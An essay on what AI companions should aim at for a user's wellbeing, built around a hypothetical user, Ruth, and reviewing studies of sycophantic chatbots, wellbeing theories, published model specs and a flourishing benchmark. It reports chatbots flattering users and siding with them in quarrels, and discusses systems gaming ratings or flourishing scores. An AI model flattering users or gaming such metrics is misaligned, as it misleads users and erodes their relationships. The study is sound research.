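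These percentages are less reliable than they look. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers, most of them about learning from human feedback, and collected later papers that cited them, so we would expect the sample to rely on preferences. The sample also stops in 2024. When two team members read the same paper, they agreed about three-quarters of the time on whether it defined values, which is only modestly better than chance when most answers are "no".

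Researchers can improve a chatbot without defining values. But if they measure success by ratings and do not say what the ratings are meant to measure, a high score shows only that the raters preferred the answers.

### Flattery and quarrels

People like answers that agree with them. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after a public backlash over how much it flattered users. Other models had the same problem. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, including a version of GPT-4o from before the update, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models told 51% of them that they were not at fault. In the version published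 in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did.

They then ran experiments to see what such answers do to people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read either an AI answer that took their side or one that said they were wrong. In another, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI model for eight rounds. The differences between those who got the flattering AI and those who got the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7, were:

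| | Imagined quarrel | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Cheng and colleagues measured people's willingness to repair the relationship by asking whether they should apologize, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. People who got the flattering AI were less willing to do these things than the other group, but they trusted their AI more, and they rated the quality of its answers about 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Both groups called their AI "objective" and "fair" about equally often.

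Developers who train chatbots on ratings like these will tend to produce ones that flatter people and leave their quarrels unresolved. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably happened already, but they measured only how people responded to flattery, and did not train a model on the ratings to see what it would learn.

The results on repairing quarrels are hard to interpret. In the conversations about real quarrels, the researchers told the comparison AI to treat the user's behavior as unjustified and morally unacceptable. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference in willingness to apologize came from the flattering AI reducing it and how much from the critical AI increasing it. The researchers also chose types of quarrel in which it is unclear who is to blame, so some of the people who didn't want to apologize may have had nothing to apologize for. Nobody checked whether the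 participants actually apologized.

### Three weeks of being agreed with

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a fairer comparison, with a neutral AI that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. They first asked people what kinds of support they wanted, and found that people cared much more about getting understanding and encouragement from those close to them than from an AI. Yet people felt they got more of both from a flattering AI than from a neutral one. The flattering AI did no better on practical advice.

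In their main experiment, 1,364 Americans took part for three weeks. Some had no AI to talk to, and the rest had 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging one. The topics included ending a friendship and neglecting sleep, because the researchers wanted cases in which too much agreement might do harm. Compared with people who had the neutral AI, those who had the flattering one:

- were less satisfied with their social lives away from the AI, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations
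- came closer to preferring the AI over friends and family as a source of advice, by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale
- spent about as much time with other people
- felt about as well understood by other people
- were no more or less humble about their own opinions, and felt no better or worse in general.

Of the four main outcomes the researchers named in advance, only where people turn for advice showed a clear effect. Satisfaction with social life was an exploratory measure, so that result needs to be replicated. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) point out in *Optimising for Flourishing* that Ibrahim and colleagues mostly report comparisons between the flattering and neutral AIs, although their study included a group with no AI. Those comparisons can't show whether people would have been more satisfied without talking to an AI.

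Ibrahim and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,099 people each had one conversation with an AI about a conflict. Compared with the neutral AI, the flattering AI did not make people blame the other person more or become worse at seeing the other side. This does not contradict Cheng and colleagues, because blaming someone is different from being unwilling to apologize. But it adds to the suspicion that part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from the critical AI.

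How much the drop in satisfaction matters depends on one's theory of wellbeing. Suppose Ruth has dinner with Ann as often as before, but finds it a little disappointing that Ann needs things explained twice. A hedonist will say that Ruth is worse off if she enjoys the dinners less. A desire theorist will ask whether Ruth now wants a kind of understanding that Ann cannot give her. A list theorist may say that the friendship is as good for Ruth as before, provided that she and Ann still know and care about each other as much. The list theorist might worry more about an earlier experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which 592 people talked to an AI about a personal problem. Those who had the flattering AI expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand would take more effort (by 0.18 standard deviations), and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough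 (by 0.26). If people act on such feelings for years, they may tell their friends less.

### Trials of chatbots as company

There is little good evidence about whether chatbots help or harm people who use them for company. Ruan and colleagues describe a randomized trial by Fang and colleagues (2025) that compared different ways of using a chatbot, such as typing and speaking. The trial used established measures of loneliness and of contact with other people, but it had no group that went without a chatbot. It could therefore show whether speaking to a chatbot leaves people lonelier than typing to one, but not whether either leaves them lonelier than doing something else.

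Ibrahim and colleagues mention several other studies that followed people for a similar length of time and also found no difference in how they felt. One of them, by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), found that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that it does not improve their wellbeing. Surveys have linked frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, but anxious and depressed people may be more likely to want someone to talk to.

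So far, researchers have found small effects on what people expect of each other, and little sign that a few weeks with a chatbot changes their mood. But a three-week trial could miss a lot of the decline in a friendship like Ruth's, which lapsed over six or seven years.

### What better-informed people would choose

Someone who thinks a person's good depends on her informed preferences can accept most of this. The Borda result and the Pell Grant example are about how to combine preferences, and she can agree that developers combine them badly. She can also say that the preferences in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were uninformed, since many participants mistook flattery for a fair assessment. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might like flattery less if they could recognize it.

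In their last experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of AI, without labels, and choose one to go on talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the flattering one. Those who did were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say its advice was useful. These 500 people had more information than the people who tried only one AI, and most still preferred the flattering one. But they had exchanged only three messages with each AI, and nobody had told them that the flattering one might make their friends seem less satisfying.

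The next experiment is to tell people about the risk of flattery and let them choose again. If most of them switched, the informed-preference theorist could say that they had never really wanted flattery. If most still chose it after understanding the risk, she would have to accept that flattery was probably better for them.

A harder problem for the informed-preference theorist is that using a chatbot may change what people want. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that preferences come in layers, from passing urges to goals, commitments and values, and that people form and revise all of them partly by using technology. The layers alone are compatible with an informed-preference theory. If Ruth wants reassurance tonight but is committed to being a good friend, the theorist can say that Ruth would, on reflection, give more weight to the commitment.

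But suppose Ruth talks to a flattering chatbot every evening for three years, and the commitment itself fades, as her wish for friends did in the unfriendly town. More information would not bring it back, because she has read all the studies and remembers her evenings with Ann well. The theorist then needs some other reason to side with the Ruth of three years ago. The developers have the same problem. If they go by Ruth's latest ratings, they will favor the preference that their own chatbot helped produce.

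## What would each theory have an AI system aim at?

Suppose Ruth has an AI companion, a chatbot that remembers their conversations and keeps her company in the evenings. Every Thursday for the past ten weeks, her friends have invited her to dinner, and she has pasted the invitation into the app and asked for a nice way to say no. Each time, the companion writes a short, warm note, and Ruth gives it five stars. In the third week, she mentioned that her friends probably only ask out of politeness.

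What the companion should do in the eleventh week depends on what its developers want it to aim at. The aim makes little difference for most requests, such as a recipe for soup, but here aiming at Ruth's ratings, her considered wishes or her friendships may lead to different replies.

### Doing what she asks

If the companion aims at high ratings, it should write another note. If Ruth asks for an excuse, it should invent a convincing cold.

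In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a more careful way to satisfy people's preferences. His ideal machine tries only to satisfy human preferences, but it is uncertain what they are and treats people's behavior as evidence about them. It would treat Ruth's stars as a clue to what she wants, not as the target. The uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch it off, since someone who tries to do so probably has information it lacks.

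Suppose the companion thinks there is a 60% chance that Ruth likes her evenings at home and a 40% chance that she would go to dinner if she felt welcome. She would ask for the same notes either way, so another fifty requests would teach it nothing about which is true. But it could ask whether she would go if she were sure her friends wanted her there. Suppose there is a 70% chance she would say yes if feeling unwelcome is what keeps her home, and a 10% chance if she likes her evenings there. If she says yes, the 40% rises to 82%. A companion that aimed at ratings would have no reason to ask unless the question improved its ratings.

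Russell's machine has more trouble with preferences that change, as Ruth's might if she talked to the companion every evening. If she came to want only the companion, she would be very easy to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system that optimizes for a person's current preferences may shift them in undesirable ways. To prevent this, developers would have to decide which changes are legitimate, and it is not obvious how. They could instead add up what Ruth wants at different times in her life, but then they would have to decide how much weight to give what she wanted three years ago. They would also be treating one person with one life to lead as a series of people with competing claims.

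### Doing what she would ask if she knew more

A companion that aims at Ruth's informed preferences should start with her remark about politeness. It can't know her friends' motives, but it can point out that people who ask only out of politeness usually stop after two or three refusals, and her friends have asked ten times. If she still wants to stay at home, it should write the note.

The most ambitious proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, from 2004. He meant it for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, rather than for a companion app. According to *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), Yudkowsky thought such a system should not act on people's current wishes, because people are often confused, ignorant and self-destructive. He thought it should instead work out what humanity would want if we were wiser,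 knew more and had longer to deliberate.

The word "coherent" expresses the hope that people's preferences would converge after reflection. But half of humanity might still favor a life among friends and the other half a life of quiet study, and the system would then have to combine their preferences. Laukkonen and colleagues do not assume that ideas of flourishing would converge. The proposal also shares with full-information theories the difficulty of comparing whole lives from one point of view.

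Even in a single app, if the companion acts on what it thinks a wiser Ruth would want, she has no way to check its prediction and can't easily tell whether it is serving her wiser self or its developers' opinions. It is safer for the companion to give her the information and let her become the better-informed person herself.

### Serving what is good for her

If friendship is on an objective list, it is good for Ruth even if she knows that her friends want her and still prefers her evenings. But, as with the hermit's niece, it doesn't follow that the companion may force the friendship on her by refusing to write the note. It might write the note and suggest a last line asking how Ann's new job is going. Ruth could delete the line, but leaving it in would make the friendship a little more likely to last.

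A hybrid theorist would want the companion to look for company that Ruth would enjoy. Perhaps dinner for eight is too much for her, but she would enjoy lunch with Ann. If no company appealed to her, the companion could drop the subject.

*Positive Alignment*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, comes close to a hybrid view, though it does not call itself one. It argues that most alignment research concentrates on preventing harm, and that a system can obey every prohibition and still do people little good. It proposes that AI should also support human and ecological flourishing, in ways that users and communities choose. The paper deliberately does not pick one theory of wellbeing, arguing that virtues help people achieve worthwhile goals, and that achieving them brings satisfaction, which in turn brings happiness. That is often true, but a dinner could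 strengthen Ruth's friendships and spoil her evening, and then it matters whether the companion is trying to promote her friendships or her enjoyment.

They answer that Ruth should decide. They distinguish guidance that a user has authorized to help her act on her deeper goals from guidance that somebody else imposes. If Ruth wrote in January that she wanted help staying in touch with her friends, the companion may remind her in March. This seems right, and people make similar arrangements with each other, as when someone asks a friend not to let him order dessert.

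What the companion should do is less clear if Ruth writes "Never mention my friends." If it obeys, it is aiming only at her latest instruction, but if it doesn't, she no longer sets its aims. Laukkonen and colleagues ask when an AI system may resist a person's stated preferences for the sake of her long-term flourishing, and leave the question open.

### Being a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI system should meet the standards of its role, so they would have the companion aim at those standards rather than at Ruth's preferences or her good. They think everyone with a stake in the role should help negotiate its standards. For a general assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. A good human secretary would write Ruth's note, but he would probably be reluctant to invent a cold, and by the eleventh week he might ask once whether everything was all right.

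Ruth's friends also have a stake in these standards, because they receive the notes. They might object to excuses a machine has made up, or to the machine writing to them at all. Ann therefore has a standing that she lacks when the system aims only at what Ruth wants or what is good for Ruth.

But nobody has settled what role an AI companion plays. A secretary should mostly stay out of Ruth's private life, while a friend of ten weeks ought to say something. A therapist would ask about the refusals but would not want to become Ruth's main company. The business that sells the app can describe it as whichever of these suits the business. If the people who negotiate the standards like flattery, they may agree on a flattering assistant. Their agreement might make that standard fair, but not necessarily good for Ruth.

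Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, suggest collecting people's values in the form of reasons. They distinguish values from preferences, goals and norms. Each value goes on a "values card", which describes what a person thinks is worth attending to in some situation. The cards form a *moral graph*, in which each link indicates that one card is wiser than another in a particular context.

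For someone who keeps turning down her friends' invitations, one card might be about helping her say no gracefully, and another about helping her notice whether she is refusing company she would enjoy. If participants think the second is wiser, the companion should follow it. Developers who collect only star ratings learn that Ruth liked the note, but the graph also shows why people think one kind of help is better than another.

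How much this achieves depends on what "wiser" means. If people can be right or wrong about which value is wiser, their judgments are evidence of something beyond their preferences. If they can't, the graph only records preferences about values instead of preferences about replies, and a population that cared little for friendship would produce a graph that gave it little weight. Even then, the graph might be a better guide than Ruth's ratings, because the participants aren't trying to get out of a dinner, as Ruth was.

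Klingefjord and colleagues also worry about systems that do what their operators intend, which could include making addictive products. A companion could follow its developer's instructions and still keep Ruth at home, if the developer earns more when she stays in. Edelman and colleagues respond to this problem with a 2025 proposal for "full-stack alignment", which Laukkonen and colleagues endorse. Edelman's group argues that we have to redesign companies, markets and rules along with the models, and represent values in a way that includes people's practices and roles. They are probably right about companions, since a business that loses money by following good instructions may not keep them for long. But this redesign is much harder to carry out than a change to the instructions.

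### Where the answers agree

The targets recommend different things mainly when Ruth has no false beliefs about her friends:

| Target | If Ruth wrongly thinks they are only being polite | If she knows they want her and still declines |
|---|---|---|
| High ratings | Write the note | Write the note |
| Current preferences, when uncertain | Ask what she wants, then help her do it | Write the note |
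| Informed preferences | Point out that they keep asking, then do as she decides | Write the note |
| Objective list | Point this out and encourage her to go | Write the note, but look for ways to keep the friendships alive |
| Hybrid good | Point this out and suggest company she might enjoy | Write the note, unless some company appeals to her |
| Norms of a good assistant | Write an honest note and ask once whether all is well | Write an honest note |

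In the first case, every target except high ratings gives the companion some reason to raise the subject. In the second, they all allow it to write the note. The companion usually won't know which case it is in, so its developers could agree on a policy without agreeing about wellbeing. The companion should write the note and, at some point, mention that her friends seem to want her there.

Developers would still disagree about what to do next. If Ruth replies that she knows and would rather stay in, most of these targets give the companion no further reason to bring it up, but the objective list gives it a reason to try again in the spring. They would also disagree about the invented cold. A preference theorist would object to it only if Ruth, on reflection, would rather not lie to her friends.

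### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Laukkonen and colleagues describe OpenAI's Model Spec as a layered hierarchy for settling conflicts between instructions from the company, developers who build on its models, and users. A December 2025 update includes instructions for the model to love humanity, be curious and be warm. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude is about eighty pages long. It relies more on ethical reasoning than on prohibitions, and calls for Claude to be helpful and ethical as well as safe.

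In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec about respecting people's real-world ties. Under that section, the model should support users' connections to the wider world, even if they think of it as a companion. The section also discourages behavior that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude should not encourage reliance that is against a person's interests, and that acceptable reliance is the kind the person would endorse on reflection. It also says that Claude may give emotional support while showing that it cares whether the person has other sources of support.

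The test of what Ruth would endorse on reflection is close to an informed-preference theory. But the constitution also treats fostering isolation as corrosive, which seems closer to an objective-list theory. It also warns against paternalism and moralizing. Under either document, the companion could write Ruth's note and say something kind about her friends. Laukkonen and colleagues want such documents to also specify which dimensions of wellbeing a model should support and how it should balance conflicting ideas of a good life.

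### Scoring the answers

A document describes how a model should behave, so we also need to test how it actually behaves. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a set of 1,229 questions about seven dimensions of life. Six of them, including relationships, health and finances, are the ones used in the Global Flourishing Study, and the seventh is faith. Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, chose five of the six because nearly everyone wants them and people value them for their own sake. He added financial stability because it helps sustain the other five.

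More than three-quarters of the questions have a correct answer. The rest are requests for advice, and other language models judge the replies, acting as experts in each dimension. The judges answer 25 weighted yes-or-no questions about a reply. A reply can also earn points in dimensions the question was not about. For example, a relationships judge can credit financial advice that recommends talking to one's family.

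Each dimension therefore has three scores, one for correct answers, one for advice on that dimension and one for relevant advice elsewhere. The benchmark combines them with a geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root. OpenAI's o3 got 69, 89 and 79 for relationships, so its score for that dimension was

(69 × 89 × 79)^(1/3) ≈ 79

A second geometric mean combines the seven dimensions into an overall score out of 100. Of the 28 models tested, o3 did best with 72, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 68 and Grok 3 with 67. None reached 90, which Hilliard and colleagues chose as the threshold for strong alignment, though they admitted it was somewhat arbitrary.

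They used geometric means so that a model could not make up for a weakness in one dimension by excelling in the others. The effect is fairly small. o3 got 43 for faith, but its overall score was still 72, only slightly below the ordinary average of its seven scores, 73. A model that scored 80 on six dimensions and 20 on relationships would still get 66 overall, the same as OpenAI's o1.

The models' average score for relationships was 67, higher than for every other dimension except finances and health, although Hilliard and colleagues say that the models consistently lagged on relationships. Of the relationships questions, the models did worst on those with correct answers, which come from sociology tests and a practice exam for family therapists. They averaged 51 on these and 83 on advice. A person can be an excellent friend without knowing any sociology, so the score of 51 is not very worrying.

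The judges are a more serious concern, because Hilliard and colleagues had not yet compared the judges' verdicts with those of human experts, and one judge came from OpenAI, whose model scored highest. The weights are also odd. The positive ones add up to 30.25, but the scoring formula assumes a maximum of 32.5, so even perfect advice would score only 93. Of the 30.25 points, 12 are for referring to the principles of a dimension or agreeing with enough of them. Another point is for strengthening supportive social connections, which a judge who sees only the reply can hardly verify.

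Ruth's companion might score badly on this test for the wrong reasons. A judge might give a polite note a quarter of a point each for being concise and actionable, which would leave it with less than 2 out of 100. A lecture on the value of friendship would score much higher, even though Ruth might stop reading it after the first paragraph.

The benchmark does include a question that suits Ruth, about how to tell whether one is isolating oneself too much. But someone who asks that has already noticed the problem, and Ruth asks only for help with a note. The models also answer each question with no earlier conversation, so the benchmark can't detect a pattern that takes ten weeks to appear. Each of the ten notes may be a good answer to that Thursday's request, even if together they help to end a friendship.

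Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that only a study following people over time could show whether advice from these models helps them flourish. Laukkonen and colleagues want such studies to track whether people grow more capable or more dependent. Because these studies take years, they also suggest early signs, such as whether people feel more autonomous, competent and connected to others, and whether they can later do without help. The companion would be doing well by that last test if Ruth began answering her friends herself, even if she still said no.

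### Would developers game a flourishing score?

Chatbots trained on ratings learn to flatter, and chatbots trained on a flourishing score would presumably learn to do whatever raised it. If the score came from the benchmark's rubric, they might learn to preach. The result could be worse if the score came from a survey of users. The benchmark bases its definition of good relationships partly on the Global Flourishing Study's question about whether people's relationships are as satisfying as they would want. An AI companion trained on Ruth's answers to that question could raise her score by making her friendships better or by teaching her to expect less of them.

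Ruan and colleagues propose including flourishing in what an AI system maximizes, using the formula

R = αΠ + βF

Here Π stands for profit or engagement, F is a measure of flourishing, and α and β are their weights. If a new feature keeps Ruth talking for longer, raising Π by 10 and lowering F by 4, then R changes by 10α − 4β. The feature therefore counts as an improvement unless flourishing has at least two and a half times the weight of profit. Ruan and colleagues expect flourishing to dominate in a future economy of abundance, but a company that needs money to pay its staff this year may give profit more weight.

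F is itself a weighted sum of six kinds of wellbeing. If the weights are equal, a feature that lowered Ruth's relational wellbeing by 6 and raised her emotional wellbeing by 7 would slightly increase F. To prevent such trades, Ruan and colleagues call for safeguards against unacceptable losses in any one kind of wellbeing. They also say their proposal needs testing, independent validation and democratic choices about the weights, and is not a ready-made reward function.

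One reply to the objection is to measure flourishing in several ways. Ruan and colleagues recommend combining what people say about their relationships with signs such as how often they see others and whether they take part in community groups. If Ruth said she was satisfied but had not seen anyone since March, the mismatch would be worth investigating, though she might turn out, like the hermit, to have nothing to complain of.

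A better reply is that developers do not have to train a system on everything they measure. They could train the companion in some other way, then survey a random sample of its users over two years and compare them with similar people who had no companion. The companion could not learn to raise survey scores that were never used in its training. Developers might still keep whichever version scored best, which would leave some pressure to game the survey. That pressure would be much weaker than if they trained the companion on a score for every conversation.

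### Who chooses the list?

VanderWeele regarded religious community as a path to flourishing, along with family, work and education, and not as one of its main components. The benchmark made faith its own dimension, drawing on work by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. Gloo, the company that directed the research, says it serves leaders and organizations committed to human flourishing. Without the faith dimension, o3's overall score would be 78 instead of 72. A secular reader may think the benchmark marks models down for something that is not part of a good life, while a religious reader may think the other lists leave out the most important part.

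Defenders of a list can reply that people who train AI systems on ratings make the same kind of choice. They decide who the raters are, what to ask them and how to combine the answers, usually without saying whose values they mean. A list published with its weights is at least easy to challenge. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks ratings are neutral, but it leaves open who should make these choices.

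One option is to ask the public. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a project in which about a thousand Americans helped draft principles for an Anthropic model, and the model trained on those principles was less biased on several measures and no less capable. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of its Model Spec that they disagreed with, but rejected some of their proposals because of the risks. These exercises make the choice of aims more legitimate, but a majority can be wrong about what is good for Ruth and would outvote a hermit.

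Laukkonen and colleagues prefer many lists to one. They imagine a market in which charities, professional bodies and communities offer sets of values that people can add to a model and drop when they like. Ruth could choose a companion that encouraged her to see her friends, and the hermit could choose one that discussed seabirds.

This would protect people from having someone else's idea of a good life imposed on them. It would do less for people who choose badly, and many seem to prefer an AI that flatters them. If providers compete for customers, the most popular values may be those of an AI that never mentions anything awkward. The AI would then be aiming at current preferences again, with people expressing them through their choice of provider instead of through star ratings.

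A short list might avoid some of these difficulties. Laukkonen and colleagues think developers could start from values that recur in many cultures, though they admit that none is universal. One such value is the *ability* to form relationships. A companion with this aim would avoid making it harder for Ruth to go to dinner later, for example by inventing excuses that her friends might see through or confirming her belief that they don't want her. It would not need to get her to go now. A desire theorist could accept this too, since Ruth may want her friends back one day.

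### Can a companion be friendly about friendship?

All these proposals assume that flourishing is a state that an AI system could bring about, and that more of it is better. The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* argues that this is a mistake. It says a flourishing life consists of practices, such as mathematics, art and friendship. Doing a practice well tends to lead to more of it being done well, as good mathematics leads to further good mathematics. Friends become closer by talking openly, and the essay treats this talk as the good of friendship itself, rather than as a way to produce some further quantity called "friendship".

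The essay's formula for acting well is "promote x x-ingly". An honest person promotes honesty, but only by honest means. This is close to Scanlon's view of what it is to value friendship. The essay adds a decision rule that scores an action by adding how well the action itself exemplifies the virtue to how much of the virtue is likely to result. Both amounts are capped, and the cap on the second is lower.

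Suppose the companion could secretly accept an invitation in Ruth's name, knowing that she would be too embarrassed to cancel. Suppose also that an act can earn up to 10 points for its kindness and up to 4 for its consequences. The trick might get 1 for kindness and 4 for consequences, a total of 5. Asking Ruth whether she would go if she felt welcome might get 8 and 1, a total of 9, so the companion should ask her. More happy dinners could not raise the trick's score, because it already has the maximum for consequences. A system that maximized the number of happy dinners would play the trick if it expected more of them that way than by asking.

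Besides a dislike of tricks, a good reason for the lower limit is that a system trying to maximize friendship will do a great deal of damage if its idea of friendship is slightly wrong. A system that restricts itself to kind and honest means can do less damage, because Ruth and her friends can still respond, object and correct it.

But people can measure flourishing without wanting anyone to maximize it. A doctor can take a patient's blood pressure without trying to get it as low as possible, and a developer can find out whether users are losing touch with their friends without telling the AI companion to make them have dinner together more often. The essay objects to making flourishing a quantity for the system to pursue, but not to measuring it in this way.

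The essay also proposes that AI systems should engage in "support practices", which help other practices, such as a user's friendships, without taking them over. A good couples' therapist, for example, contributes to a marriage but is not part of it. This is an attractive model for Ruth's companion, and it suggests that the companion should not try to replace her friends. The essay acknowledges that a devoted enough therapist might harm everyone else for the sake of one couple, so it argues that general virtues such as kindness and honesty have to govern every practice.

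However, the couple asked for therapy, while Ruth has asked only for a note, so the companion has to judge whether it would be kind to say more. Writing the note without comment seems kind each Thursday, and Ruth would agree. If friendship is good for her only because she wants it, and she really has stopped wanting it, then just writing the note is the kind thing to do. If friendship is good for her anyway, a kind companion would gently bring up friendship again in a month or two. So developers who want their companion to be kind, and not to maximize anything, still need a view about why friendship is good for people.
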